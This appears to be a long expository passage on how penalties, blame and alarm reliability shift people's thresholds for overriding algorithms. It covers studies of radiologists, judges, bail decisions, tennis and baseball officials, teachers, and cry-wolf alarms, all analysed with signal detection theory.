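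The extra losses can arise without any institutional penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess derive them from prospect theory, in which people compare outcomes with a reference point and give losses more weight than equal gains. If the judge treats the recommended action as the reference point and weights losses λ times as heavily as gains, the judge behaves exactly as if Δ_I were (λ − 1)c_I and Δ_II were (λ − 1)c_II. When λ is 2, the threshold for releasing someone against advice falls from 25% to about 14%, so an organisation could abolish every formal penalty and still see too few overrides.

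The model also assumes that the judge weighs the two basic errors as society does. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that if the judge and the designer weigh them differently, pressure to follow the algorithm may improve decisions from the designer's point of view.

### When every override carries a charge

In the main model, a judge who overrides the algorithm and turns out to be right pays nothing. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a variant in which any deviation costs something, whatever the outcome. An employer might demand a written justification for each override, for example, or a supervisor might simply dislike being contradicted. With a charge of d for going against advice to jail, the judge releases the defendant when

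p ≤ (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II).

A charge of d on every override adds d to the cost of a needless override and subtracts d from the benefit of a needed one. A small charge on every override can therefore have the same effect as a large penalty on needless ones. At costs of 1 and 3, a charge of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 12.5%, as does a Δ_II of 4.

If the charge exceeds c_I, which is 1 in this example, the judge never releases anyone against advice, even when certain that the defendant is harmless. No finite penalty on mistakes has this effect, because a judge who is certain of being right expects no penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess find this prediction less realistic for the professions they discuss, but think it fits a designer who charges for deviation regardless of the outcome.

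Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam, of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, ran a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers received a recommendation from an AI and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Managers then set the decision-makers' bonuses. According to a press release on ResponseSource, some managers could see all of the recommendations, others only one, and others none. Managers paid lower bonuses to people who departed from the AI's advice, even when doing so led to a better decision and a better outcome. The decision-makers responded by relying on the AI too much.

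The result matters because a penalty for successful overrides removes the main reason to attempt one. However, neither the press release nor Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations, even when correct* gives the number of participants or the amount by which bonuses fell. The two accounts also differ on whether managers were rewarding decisions (the release) or outcomes (Workplace Journal). This affects how to interpret the experiment, because a manager who pays for good decisions may think that someone who beat a usually reliable algorithm was just lucky, but luck is no reason to cut the bonus if the manager pays for outcomes.

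### Radiologists before mock jurors

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Bernstein and colleagues tested a penalty that many doctors fear by asking 1,334 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in a patient's chest. The radiologist was wrong in every version, but the versions differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI, what the AI had found, and whether jurors learned how often it made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the design and gives rounded results.

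| What jurors heard about the AI | Jurors who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| It also found no bleed | half |
| It also found no bleed, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | one-third |
| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| It flagged the bleed, and jurors learned that half of its flags are false | 48.8% |

The patient suffers the same injury whether the radiologist dismisses a correct flag (a needless override) or accepts a false all-clear (a missed override). Jurors nevertheless condemned the needless override more often, by 73% to 50%. McLaughlin and Spiess assume the same pattern, in which being wrong against the machine's advice carries an additional loss.

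The evidence that agreeing with the AI protects a radiologist is weaker. The share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was about six percentage points lower when the AI also missed the bleed than when there was no AI. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 270 people, and a six-point gap could easily arise by chance. The increase of nearly 17 points when the radiologist dismissed a correct flag is too large to attribute to chance.

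Jurors may have been punishing carelessness rather than disobedience, though. If an AI found the bleed, it was probably visible on the scan, and jurors might have expected a careful radiologist to see it. The effect of disclosing error rates is consistent with this reading. When half of a system's flags are wrong, a flag is much weaker evidence of what a competent person should have noticed, and the disclosure removed the whole increase. Bernstein offers a related explanation, that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn that it makes errors. The jurors' motives don't change the expected cost to a radiologist of dismissing a flag.

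That cost alone would not move a threshold much. If a radiologist cares only about the chance of losing in court, missing a bleed that the AI flagged is about 1.3 times as costly as missing one without AI (72.9% versus 56.3%). For a radiologist with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, that increase in β raises the threshold for dismissing a flag by only 0.13 standard deviations. The tenfold increase for the assembly worker raised the threshold by 1.15.

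The other side of the payoff matrix could have a larger effect. A radiologist who accepts a false flag orders another scan or test, and the patient undergoes it. McLaughlin and Spiess think an insurer may penalize a doctor for ordering an unnecessary test, but a lawsuit is unlikely. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, a co-author of the juror study, similarly argues that radiologists have incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients bear the resulting anxiety, discomfort and further care. If a radiologist felt only a tenth of the burden of an unnecessary follow-up, β would rise tenfold, before adding any effect from jurors. Radiologists presumably care about their patients as well as about lawsuits, so the actual increase should be smaller.

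A follow-up study by the same group, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, shows that the penalty depends on how the radiologist reached the decision. The researchers gave 282 mock jurors the brain-bleed case, and in every version the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist rejected the flag. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice.

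The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study, although the two studies used different participants and somewhat different questions. A hospital could therefore reduce the personal risk of an override, without changing the AI or the law, by letting radiologists commit to a reading before they see the AI's. This would take more time, and it may change what radiologists decide as well as what jurors think of them. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people followed an algorithm more closely if they saw its advice before forming a provisional judgement.

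Both studies used written cases, with members of the public as jurors. According to Penn State, researchers use hypothetical cases because most malpractice claims settle out of court and outside the public record, and those that reach court take years. The jurors did not deliberate or hear opposing lawyers, who might well argue about the AI's error rate. Every patient in the studies had a real abnormality, so the results show how jurors treat a radiologist who needlessly overrides a flag or fails to override a mistaken all-clear. They don't show how people would judge a radiologist who accepted a false flag and sent a healthy patient for an unnecessary procedure.

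### Judges and public blame

The experiments with judges found no comparable penalty. Ozer and colleagues tested whether the public blames judges more for mistakes made against an algorithm's advice. Their scenario closely resembles one described by the legal scholar Surden, in which a judge releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score and the defendant then commits a crime. Surden argued that the judge could face a backlash because the ignored score is on record, and that following the algorithm is safer. Judges may believe this themselves. Albright, who studied bail decisions in Kentucky, suggests that judges follow lenient recommendations partly because they expect some of the blame to fall on the recommendation.

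In the first experiment, respondents read about a judge who granted probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then caused another crash and killed a pedestrian. Some read that the judge had decided alone, and others that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Respondents then rated how much the judge was to blame, from 1 to 10. Ozer and colleagues pooled two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people, chosen to resemble the US population. They had registered their hypotheses before analysing the data, and expected agreeing with the algorithm to reduce blame and disagreeing to increase it.

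A judge who followed the algorithm's mistaken advice received more blame than a judge who decided alone, by 9% of the scale's length. A judge who rejected the algorithm's correct advice also received more blame than one who decided alone, by about 6%. The two increases did not differ significantly, and blame did not depend significantly on whether the advice came from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less.

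A second preregistered experiment, with 1,423 people, compared only a judge acting alone, a judge who agreed with the algorithm and a judge who disagreed with it. The increases in blame were smaller and no longer significant. When the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, respondents with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least. Only a minority trusted experts enough to blame this judge more than one who had decided alone. Respondents seemed to blame a judge who had followed the advice partly because they felt the judge should have exercised independent judgement. Ozer and colleagues are cautious about this last finding because the method is vulnerable to confounding and the estimates were not very robust.

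The first experiment gave each version of the story to several hundred people, enough to reveal a gap anywhere near as large as the one for radiologists, so sample size does not explain the contrast with the jurors. A more plausible explanation is that the radiologist had to detect something, while the judge had to predict it. The bleed was already on the scan, so the AI's flag shows that it could be found. The crash had not yet happened when the judge decided, and an algorithm that recommended prison may have been right by luck. Respondents may also expect more independence from a judge than from a radiologist. No experiment has yet compared the two professions directly, so both explanations are guesses.

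Judges may also fear consequences that ratings of blame don't measure. A newspaper or an election opponent could treat an ignored risk score as far more serious than the average survey respondent does, although Ozer and colleagues found no effect on people's willingness to vote for the judge. Judges who expect a backlash will raise their thresholds even if it would never come, and evidence about actual public opinion might help to lower those thresholds.

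### When overriding looks competent

Some evaluators may reward people for overriding, which lowers the threshold for doing so. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker predicting which of two equally likely outcomes will occur, with the help of an algorithm. Highly skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm and should rely on their own judgement, while less skilled workers are less accurate than the algorithm and should always follow it. Workers know their own skill and want to appear as skilled as possible. The employer does not know a worker's skill but sees the worker's prediction, the algorithm's prediction and the outcome.

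Efficient behaviour cannot last in this situation. If less skilled workers always followed the algorithm, any override would prove that the worker was highly skilled, so less skilled workers would start overriding too. Weitzner shows that in the only equilibrium where predictions carry information, highly skilled workers always report their own judgement, and less skilled workers sometimes override the algorithm when they disagree with it, even though they are more likely to be wrong.

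For example, suppose that the highly skilled worker is right 90% of the time, the algorithm 80% and the less skilled worker 60%, that their errors are independent and that the two kinds of worker are equally common. When the less skilled worker disagrees with the algorithm, the algorithm is right 73% of the time, but the worker overrides it in about 55% of these cases. Average accuracy across both kinds of worker would be 85% if everyone used the algorithm efficiently. Instead it is 79.5%, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. The employer starts with a 50% belief that a worker is highly skilled and revises it as follows.

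| | Worker was right | Worker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Overrode the algorithm** | 73% | 31% |
| **Agreed with the algorithm** | 54% | 13% |

A needless override leaves the worker with a better reputation (31%) than a missed override (13%), the reverse of what McLaughlin and Spiess assume. The needless override at least suggests that the worker had an independent opinion, which highly skilled workers need more often. Survey respondents who thought a judge should have relied less on the algorithm may have had a similar intuition. Weitzner also cites research by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations.

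The managers in the bonus experiment did the opposite and paid less even for successful overrides. This may be because Weitzner's employer is trying to find out who is worth keeping, and a worker who only repeats the algorithm's output adds nothing to it. A manager who pays a bonus for a single task has less reason to care about this and may see an override as an unnecessary risk.

Field data on bail decisions fit Weitzner's prediction that people override too often, but do not establish their motive. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Weitzner acknowledges that some of these judges may simply have been making mistakes.

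If most overrides make decisions worse, a penalty for needless ones could be useful. In the example with 90%, 80% and 60% accuracy, a penalty heavy enough to stop all overrides would raise average accuracy only from 79.5% to 80%, because it would also stop the highly skilled worker from overriding. A more moderate penalty could do better, because 73% of the less skilled worker's overrides are needless, compared with 31% of the highly skilled worker's, so the less skilled worker would pay more than twice as often per override. A penalty of the right size would stop only the less skilled worker from overriding, and average accuracy would return to 85%. A flat charge on every override could achieve the same result, but only within a much narrower range of sizes, since both workers would pay it every time they override.

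## How far people shift their threshold when costs change

To set a penalty just large enough to stop the less skilled worker from overriding, an employer has to know how strongly people respond to penalties. The formula for β gives only the best threshold, while experiments and field data show how far people move towards it.

### Under-adjustment in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, a participant decides on each trial whether a faint signal was present. The experimenter pays for correct answers and charges for wrong ones, then changes these amounts, or the share of trials that contain a signal, and compares the participant's β with the β that would earn the most on average. Because the signals stay the same, sensitivity should too, so changes in the hit and false-alarm rates mostly reflect a shift in the threshold.

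*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) summarises a large body of research showing that people often adjust their thresholds too little in response to both base rates and payoffs, a result known as "sluggish beta". Many early psychology experiments found this, as did later studies of visual inspection, dental images, quality control and military target detection. People also give too little weight to a machine's alerts.

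Meyer and Kuchar don't say how large the shortfall is, but an assumed size shows why it matters. Suppose the assembly worker moves the threshold only half as far from the neutral point as the formula requires. Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of β, the worker then behaves as if β were the square root of its actual value. The table applies this to the two penalised workers with a d′ of 2.

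| β that the worker's costs call for | Faults caught with full adjustment | Faults caught with half adjustment | Factory's loss with full adjustment | Factory's loss with half adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 45% | 67% | about 2,830 | about 1,940 |
| 95 | 10% | 44% | about 4,500 | about 2,850 |

The factory benefits here when the worker shifts the threshold less than their own costs warrant, because those costs poorly reflected the factory's interests. The effect is greatest when the evidence is weak. A worker with a d′ of 1 and a β of 95 would catch about one fault in 40,000 if they shifted the threshold fully, but nearly 4% of faults if they shifted it halfway.

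The same habit of adjusting halfway does harm when a high threshold is justified. With the better robot, which goes wrong in only 0.5% of cycles, the best β is 9.95 even without a penalty. A worker with this habit would stop too many sound cycles and raise the factory's loss from about 360 to about 455 per 1,000 cycles.

### Why people stop short

One possible explanation is that people learn very little from experience about where the best threshold lies. For the worker whose costs call for a β of 9.5, half adjustment costs the worker about 0.9 more per cycle than full adjustment. But most cycles cost nothing and a few cost 50 or 100, so the average fluctuates a great deal. The worker would need nearly 3,000 cycles at each threshold before the difference was twice its standard error.

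People may also care about being right, whatever the experimenter pays them. If signals and non-signals are equally common, the neutral threshold gives the most correct answers, so a participant who wants both money and correct answers will settle somewhere between that threshold and the most profitable one. This can't be the whole explanation, because people also adjust too little to base rates, even though a high threshold gives the most correct answers when signals are rare.

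Another possible explanation is probability matching, in which people report a signal about as often as signals occur. If 5% of cycles are faulty, a worker with a d′ of 2 who stopped exactly 5% of cycles would have a β of about 7. The most accurate threshold has a β of 19, so matching looks like under-adjustment to the base rate. However, a strict matcher would ignore payoffs, and most participants respond to them.

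Overconfident people would respond too little to both, because the right threshold is ln β divided by d′ and they overestimate their own sensitivity (d′). A worker with a d′ of 2 who believed it was 3 would shift the threshold only two-thirds as far as they should. Several of these causes may operate at once, and researchers cannot tell them apart using only hits and false alarms from a single payoff matrix.

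### Tennis officials under public review

Laboratory payoffs are usually small sums of money. In professional tennis, the consequences of error changed for experienced officials at work. In March 2006, the men's tour began to let players challenge line calls. After a challenge, a stadium screen showed where the ball had landed according to Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras. Any call that Hawk-Eye contradicted was publicly overturned.

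*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared officials' initial calls with and without this review. Hawk-Eye was already recording ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge, so accuracy could be measured the same way in both periods. Its average reported error is 3.6 mm. The records don't list the original calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, the officials must have called it in. The researchers took the calls that Hawk-Eye had reversed from challenge records, and used match videos to check their rules for inferring calls.

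Under this system, the consequences of an official's mistake depend on which way the call was wrong. If an official calls an out ball "in", reversing the call usually gives the challenger the point. If an official calls a good ball "out" during a rally, play stops and the rally cannot resume. The chair umpire must then judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. Players can dispute that judgement too.

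After review began, officials called more close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. These estimates adjust for speed, score, round and type of tournament. The pattern suggests that officials shifted their threshold, because better eyesight or closer attention should have reduced both kinds of mistake.

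In this estimate of the shift, an out ball is the signal and an "out" call, which stops play, is the response. Officials called "in" on 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line before review and on 49.0% afterwards. If about equal numbers landed on each side, officials initially called "out" on 75% of the out balls and 39% of the good ones. The reported changes then move c from about −0.20 to −0.02, a little under a fifth of a standard deviation, and raise β by about a fifth. Officials behaved as if wrongly stopping play had become about 20% more costly relative to letting an out ball go. If they adjusted only halfway, the actual relative cost rose by about 40%.

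Within 100 mm of the line, players' challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. Officials who only wanted to avoid being overruled should therefore have called more balls out, not fewer. Assuming the two mistakes had mattered equally to them before review, and reversals were the only new penalty, a shift towards "in" would make sense only if they found the reversal of an "out" call at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as the reversal of an "in" call.

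Officials' calls within matches support the idea that they respond to reversals. After a reversed "out" call, officials were more likely to call later close balls in, by 11.5 points compared with after an upheld "out" call. After a reversed "in" call, they were less likely to do so, by 6.7 points compared with after an upheld "in" call, although this estimate is less certain. Players choose what to challenge, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

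Learning could plausibly explain the shift too. Before review was introduced, officials called too many of the closest balls out, which Almog and colleagues say is consistent with research on how people perceive moving objects. Repeated correction might have taught officials about this bias, and the estimated c did end up close to neutral. But learning should also have made the closest calls more accurate. For serves within 20 mm of the line, the error rate instead rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%. Reluctance to stop play explains that increase more easily than learning does.

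Within 100 mm of the line, officials' overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, with a standard error of 0.8, which is compatible with no change. The rate for shots other than serves fell by 2.3 points, which was also not statistically significant at the usual level. These results give no sign that officials became careless because a machine would catch their errors.

The evidence for the shift is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The sample has 109 matches from seven tournaments before review and 589 from 28 tournaments afterwards, and tournaments were not randomly assigned to review. Taken alone, the 4.1-point fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), and the 8.6-point rise is borderline (p = 0.052). The stronger result is the 14.5-point gap (p = 0.034) between the change just outside the line and the average change up to 40 mm inside it. When the researchers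 compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the gap shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer significant. They also could not identify individual officials, although a senior official told them that the pool of umpires and their training had not changed substantially.

In this study, the tennis officials decide first and the machine can overrule them, so the results concern how unequal penalties for two errors affect a person's threshold, not how people override machines. A worker with a stop button has a similar reason to hesitate if a needless stop leads to an argument and a missed fault does not. But the worker also has to judge a machine's reliability, which the officials do not.

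A change in threshold can also change the value of review. Almog and colleagues calculate that if officials had kept making their old mistakes, corrections would have removed 3.68 errors from every 100 calls within 100 mm of the line. Including the change in initial calls, the reduction is 4.86. If both types of error are equally harmful and corrections have no downside, the change makes review about 32% more valuable. If a mistaken "in" does more than about four times the harm of a mistaken "out", the change makes review less valuable. An organisation that tests a monitoring system on old decisions may therefore overestimate or underestimate its value.

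### Baseball umpires and the challenge system

Baseball umpires seem to respond to the consequences of a call even when no machine reviews it. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through an imaginary zone above home plate, and a ball if it did not. A third strike puts the batter out, and a fourth ball sends the batter to first base. Stanford Magazine's *Do We Shy Away from Pivotal Calls* reports that Etan Green and David Daniels studied more than a million pitches and found that umpires become less willing to call a strike when the batter already has two. At the corners of the zone, the probability of a called strike drops by as much as 19 percentage points. When the batter has three balls, umpires become more willing to call a strike.

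Green interprets this as reluctance to make a pivotal call, which would make sense if umpires consider a mistake worse when it ends the batter's turn. But the count may also change the base rate. A pitcher with two strikes can more safely aim outside the zone to tempt the batter to swing, so an umpire has some reason to expect fewer true strikes.

In 2026 Major League Baseball introduced a challenge system much like the one in tennis. The umpire calls every pitch, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately ask for an automated ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026. Players made 8,447 challenges in the first 1,974 games of the 2026 season, and 53.6% succeeded.

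Lee and colleagues measured where umpires switch from calling balls to calling strikes, and how sharply they switch. The location of this boundary corresponds to the threshold, and its sharpness to sensitivity. They compared both measures in 2026 with projections from the trends of the previous 11 seasons. The boundary had moved further inward than projected, so umpires were less willing to call strikes than expected. Its sharpness was close to the projection.

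The trade-off is clearest for changeups, slower pitches meant to deceive the batter. Umpires wrongly called strikes on an average of 40.8% of changeups just outside the reference zone between 2015 and 2025, and on 20.2% in 2026. The share of changeups just inside the zone that they wrongly called balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%. For fastballs, wrongly called strikes fell sharply and wrongly called balls hardly changed, partly because umpires had been growing more precise for years.

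The league also introduced a new definition of the strike zone in 2026. Lee and colleagues measured all 12 seasons against one fixed zone and adjusted for the official definitions, but they acknowledge that the new zone, the challenges or both could explain the change in calling. Umpires who had learned a smaller zone would also have moved the boundary inward. The season-to-season change is therefore weaker evidence than the tennis study of how people respond to the consequences of errors, even though the sample is far larger.

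Comparisons within a game avoid this problem because the definition stays the same. Almog and colleagues cite work by Michopoulos and colleagues (2026) showing that unequal pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within games. Lee and colleagues found that after the system turned a called ball into a strike, umpires expanded that edge of the zone for the rest of the game, compared with games in which the original call stood. After the system turned a strike into a ball, they tended to contract it, but this effect was not significant. Neither response was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, although the estimates do not rule out a small lasting effect.

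A single public correction may therefore wear off quickly, while a permanent rule may have a lasting effect. In tennis, the tendency to call close balls in grew over the months after review began. In baseball, challenges did not remove the influence of the count on umpires' calls. In 2026, the strike zone they called was still widest with three balls and no strikes, and narrowest with no balls and two strikes.

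### Advice that changes the cost of a mistake

Bail decisions are a closer match to override decisions, because the judge receives a recommendation and can reject it. Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023) describes a change in Kentucky in June 2011. Judges there already saw an algorithm's risk scores, and they then began to receive recommendations as well, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. Researchers can therefore compare similar defendants with and without a recommendation, where the judge knows the risk score in both cases.

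Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to estimate the effect of a recommendation itself. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The estimate has fallen since earlier versions of the paper, which gave 50% in March 2024 and 40% in November 2024.

Albright attributes the effect to reputational cover, since some of the blame can fall on the recommendation. This makes a missed override less damaging for the judge, who therefore needs stronger evidence before setting stricter terms than the algorithm advised.

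The design makes it unlikely that judges simply learned something new about the defendant's risk, but it doesn't prove that they wanted protection from blame. A recommendation can also act as a default or a reference point, which has the same effect as a penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. The result doesn't conflict with the survey experiments by Ozer and colleagues, since judges may seek protection that the public would not give them.

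An election temporarily makes a visible mistake more damaging to a judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. This timing suggests that their incentives changed temporarily, since a lasting improvement in their view of the algorithm would have continued to affect their decisions after the election. Pretrial misconduct changed little, which suggests that the extra detentions did not prevent much harm.

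Overrides can become weaker even when payoffs stay the same, as a study of teachers correcting an AI's marks shows. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the five answers were correct. In the harsh version four were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and in the lenient version one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an algorithm. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

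When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.39 points if they believed the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they believed it came from an algorithm. Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, after statistical adjustment. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%, and adjustment would normally change the estimate less in a randomised experiment of this size. When the proposed mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

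The teachers had the evidence in front of them, so poor sensitivity is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. But they had to choose a number, and a teacher who raised the mark from 5 to 6 had overridden the proposal without fully correcting it. The gap therefore reflects both whether teachers overrode the proposal and how much they corrected it. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect in the harsh version to the algorithm's perceived ability and responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the algorithm less favourably than the colleague on average. The label clearly affected some corrections, but the experiment doesn't establish why, and it didn't test how teachers would respond to a penalty.

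### Fewer overrides or none

Three of the field results are precise enough to convert into threshold shifts and compare roughly. The conversions assume that the evidence follows a bell curve, and the bail conversion also assumes that judges would have been lenient in 30–50% of marginal cases without a recommendation.

| Setting | Observed change | Approximate shift in threshold (standard deviations) |
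|---|---|---|
| Tennis, after public review began | Close balls called in rose from 42.8% to 49.0% | 0.2 |
| Baseball, with two strikes | Called strikes fell by up to 19 points at the corners | At least 0.5 where the fall was largest |
| Kentucky bail, with a lenient recommendation | Lenient decisions rose by 30–40% in marginal cases | 0.25–0.5 |

The assembly worker would still use the stop button after a shift of this size. With a d′ of 2 and no penalty, the worker catches about 85% of faults. Raising the threshold by half a standard deviation would reduce that to about 70%. To miss 99% of faults, the worker would have to raise the threshold by about 3.3 standard deviations, more than six times as far.

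But the effect of a shift depends on where the threshold starts. A worker who already catches only 10% of faults would catch about 4% if the threshold rose by another half a standard deviation. If the evidence in a job also has a maximum strength, a modest shift could put the threshold above anything the worker will ever see. Moderate penalties can therefore end overriding when the worker already has other reasons to hold back, such as rare faults or a machine whose judgment is usually better than the worker's.

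None of these studies tested a penalty as severe as dismissal or a ruinous lawsuit, and the sluggish adjustment seen with small payments may not occur under such a threat. The officials and judges also had to decide every case that came before them, whereas a supervisor whose machine runs unless somebody stops it can respond to a penalty by no longer looking for faults.

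## False alerts and the cry-wolf effect

A factory whose supervisors have stopped looking for faults can install an alarm to signal when they should look. The alarm gives the worker at the stop button a second source of evidence, but it also makes errors. After enough false alerts, the worker may respond to true ones more slowly or not at all. This is called the cry-wolf effect. Part of the effect is sound reasoning, because an alert that is usually false is weak evidence of a fault. Any further loss of response must have another cause, such as wandering attention, too much work or a mistaken idea of how often the alarm is right.

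### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the assembly robot has a fault in 1% of cycles. Its new alarm catches 95% of the faults and also sounds in 10% of the fault-free cycles. In 10,000 cycles, it gives 95 true alerts and 990 false ones. The alarm's predictive value, the probability that an alert is true, is 95/1,085, or about 9%.

The alarm is still a good detector. Its sensitivity (d′) is about 2.9, and its predictive value would be 90% if half of all cycles were faulty. Most of its alerts are false only because sound cycles outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors often have a low predictive value.

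The factory could raise the alarm's threshold until half of its alerts were true, but the alarm would then miss about a third of the faults instead of 5%. Designers rarely accept that trade. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe a "fail-safe approach" in most safety-related workplaces, where designers set alarms to respond to the slightest deviation so they miss as few critical events as possible.

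Even an alert with a predictive value of 9% is useful, because it raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 9%. Without an alert, the probability falls from 1% to about 0.06%, since only 5 of the 8,915 silent cycles are faulty.

### One threshold after an alert and another after silence

An ideal worker would use this information by holding two thresholds for stopping the robot, a low one when the alarm has sounded and a high one when it hasn't. Robinson and Sorkin proposed this model, the contingent criterion, in 1985. Meyer and Kuchar give the formulas, which multiply the usual β by a factor for what the alarm has just done:

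β after an alert = [C(needless) / C(missed)] × [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [F(alarm) / H(alarm)]

β after silence = [C(needless) / C(missed)] × [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(1 − F(alarm)) / (1 − H(alarm))]

P(right) and P(wrong) are the probabilities that the robot is right or wrong. H(alarm) is the share of faults that set off the alarm (0.95), and F(alarm) is the share of fault-free cycles that set it off (0.10). An alert therefore divides β by 9.5, and silence multiplies it by 18.

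The table applies the formulas to a worker with a d′ of 2 whose own evidence is independent of the alarm's. The cost ratio is 0.05 when the worker has the same costs as the factory, 5 for a needless stop and 100 for a missed fault. A penalty of 45 for each needless stop raises the ratio to 0.5.

| Cost ratio | Alarm | β | Faults stopped | Sound cycles stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None installed | 4.95 | 58% | 3.6% |
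| 0.05 | Has sounded | 0.52 | 91% | 25% |
| 0.05 | Is silent | 89 | 11% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | None installed | 49.5 | 17% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | Has sounded | 5.2 | 57% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | Is silent | 891 | 0.8% | less than 0.001% |

Over all cycles, the alarm raises the share of faults stopped from 58% to 87% for the unpenalised worker and from 17% to 54% for the penalised worker. An alarm can therefore be well worth having even when ten out of eleven of its alerts are false.

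If the worker can't see the robot and has only the alert to go on, the best response to such an alarm depends heavily on the penalty. An unpenalised worker should stop the robot whenever the probability of a fault is above 4.8%. An alert raises that probability to 9%, so this worker should respond to every alert. A penalised worker should stop the robot only above 33%, and so should ignore every alert, even though the alarm is equally accurate.

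Dividing the β after silence by the β after an alert cancels out the costs, so the best gap between the thresholds, measured in ln β, depends only on the quality of the alarm, as Meyer and Kuchar note. Here β is 171 times as high after silence as after an alert, which puts the thresholds about 2.6 standard deviations apart for a worker with a d′ of 2. A penalty raises both thresholds by the same amount.

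People usually keep their two thresholds closer together than they should. In an early experiment that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants listened for a faint sound while a light indicated when it was likely. They shifted their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, as did participants in later studies with simulated production tasks. If the unpenalised assembly worker shifted only half as far from their no-alarm threshold, they would stop 75% of the faults instead of 87%.

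People make the opposite error when an alarm is useless. Meyer's experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* included warnings that were unrelated to the actual situation. Participants kept responding to them throughout, and had particular trouble ignoring those that were part of the display they were judging. People therefore give some weight to worthless alarms, even though they give too little to good ones.

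Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, point out that anyone who tends to agree with an aid will appear to have a lower threshold after a "yes" and a higher one after a "no". A shift in a person's average threshold therefore doesn't prove that they are using two thresholds. In the study, participants judged whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models, ranging from a statistically ideal combination of the person's and the aid's judgments to settling disagreements by coin flip. Participants performed most like the two least efficient models.

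*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested two explanations for people's inefficient use of automated aids. People might shift their thresholds too little on every trial, or they might obey the aid on some trials and ignore it on others. A mixture of the two fitted the data best. Operators who seem to have become more cautious about alerts may therefore be ignoring some and judging the rest as before.

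### Responding as often as the alarm is right

The ideal worker already knows the alarm's predictive value, but real workers have to learn it, usually from experience. With a predictive value of 9%, about one worker in six would get no true alert among the first 20. The best-known name for this kind of learning comes from the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, which dealt with how warnings lose credibility when the threatened event doesn't happen.

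James Bliss and colleagues studied how often people respond to alarms of different reliability. Bartlett and McCarley cite their 1995 work as an example of probability matching in people who cannot check the underlying data. If 25% of alerts are true, people who match that probability respond to about 25% of all alerts.

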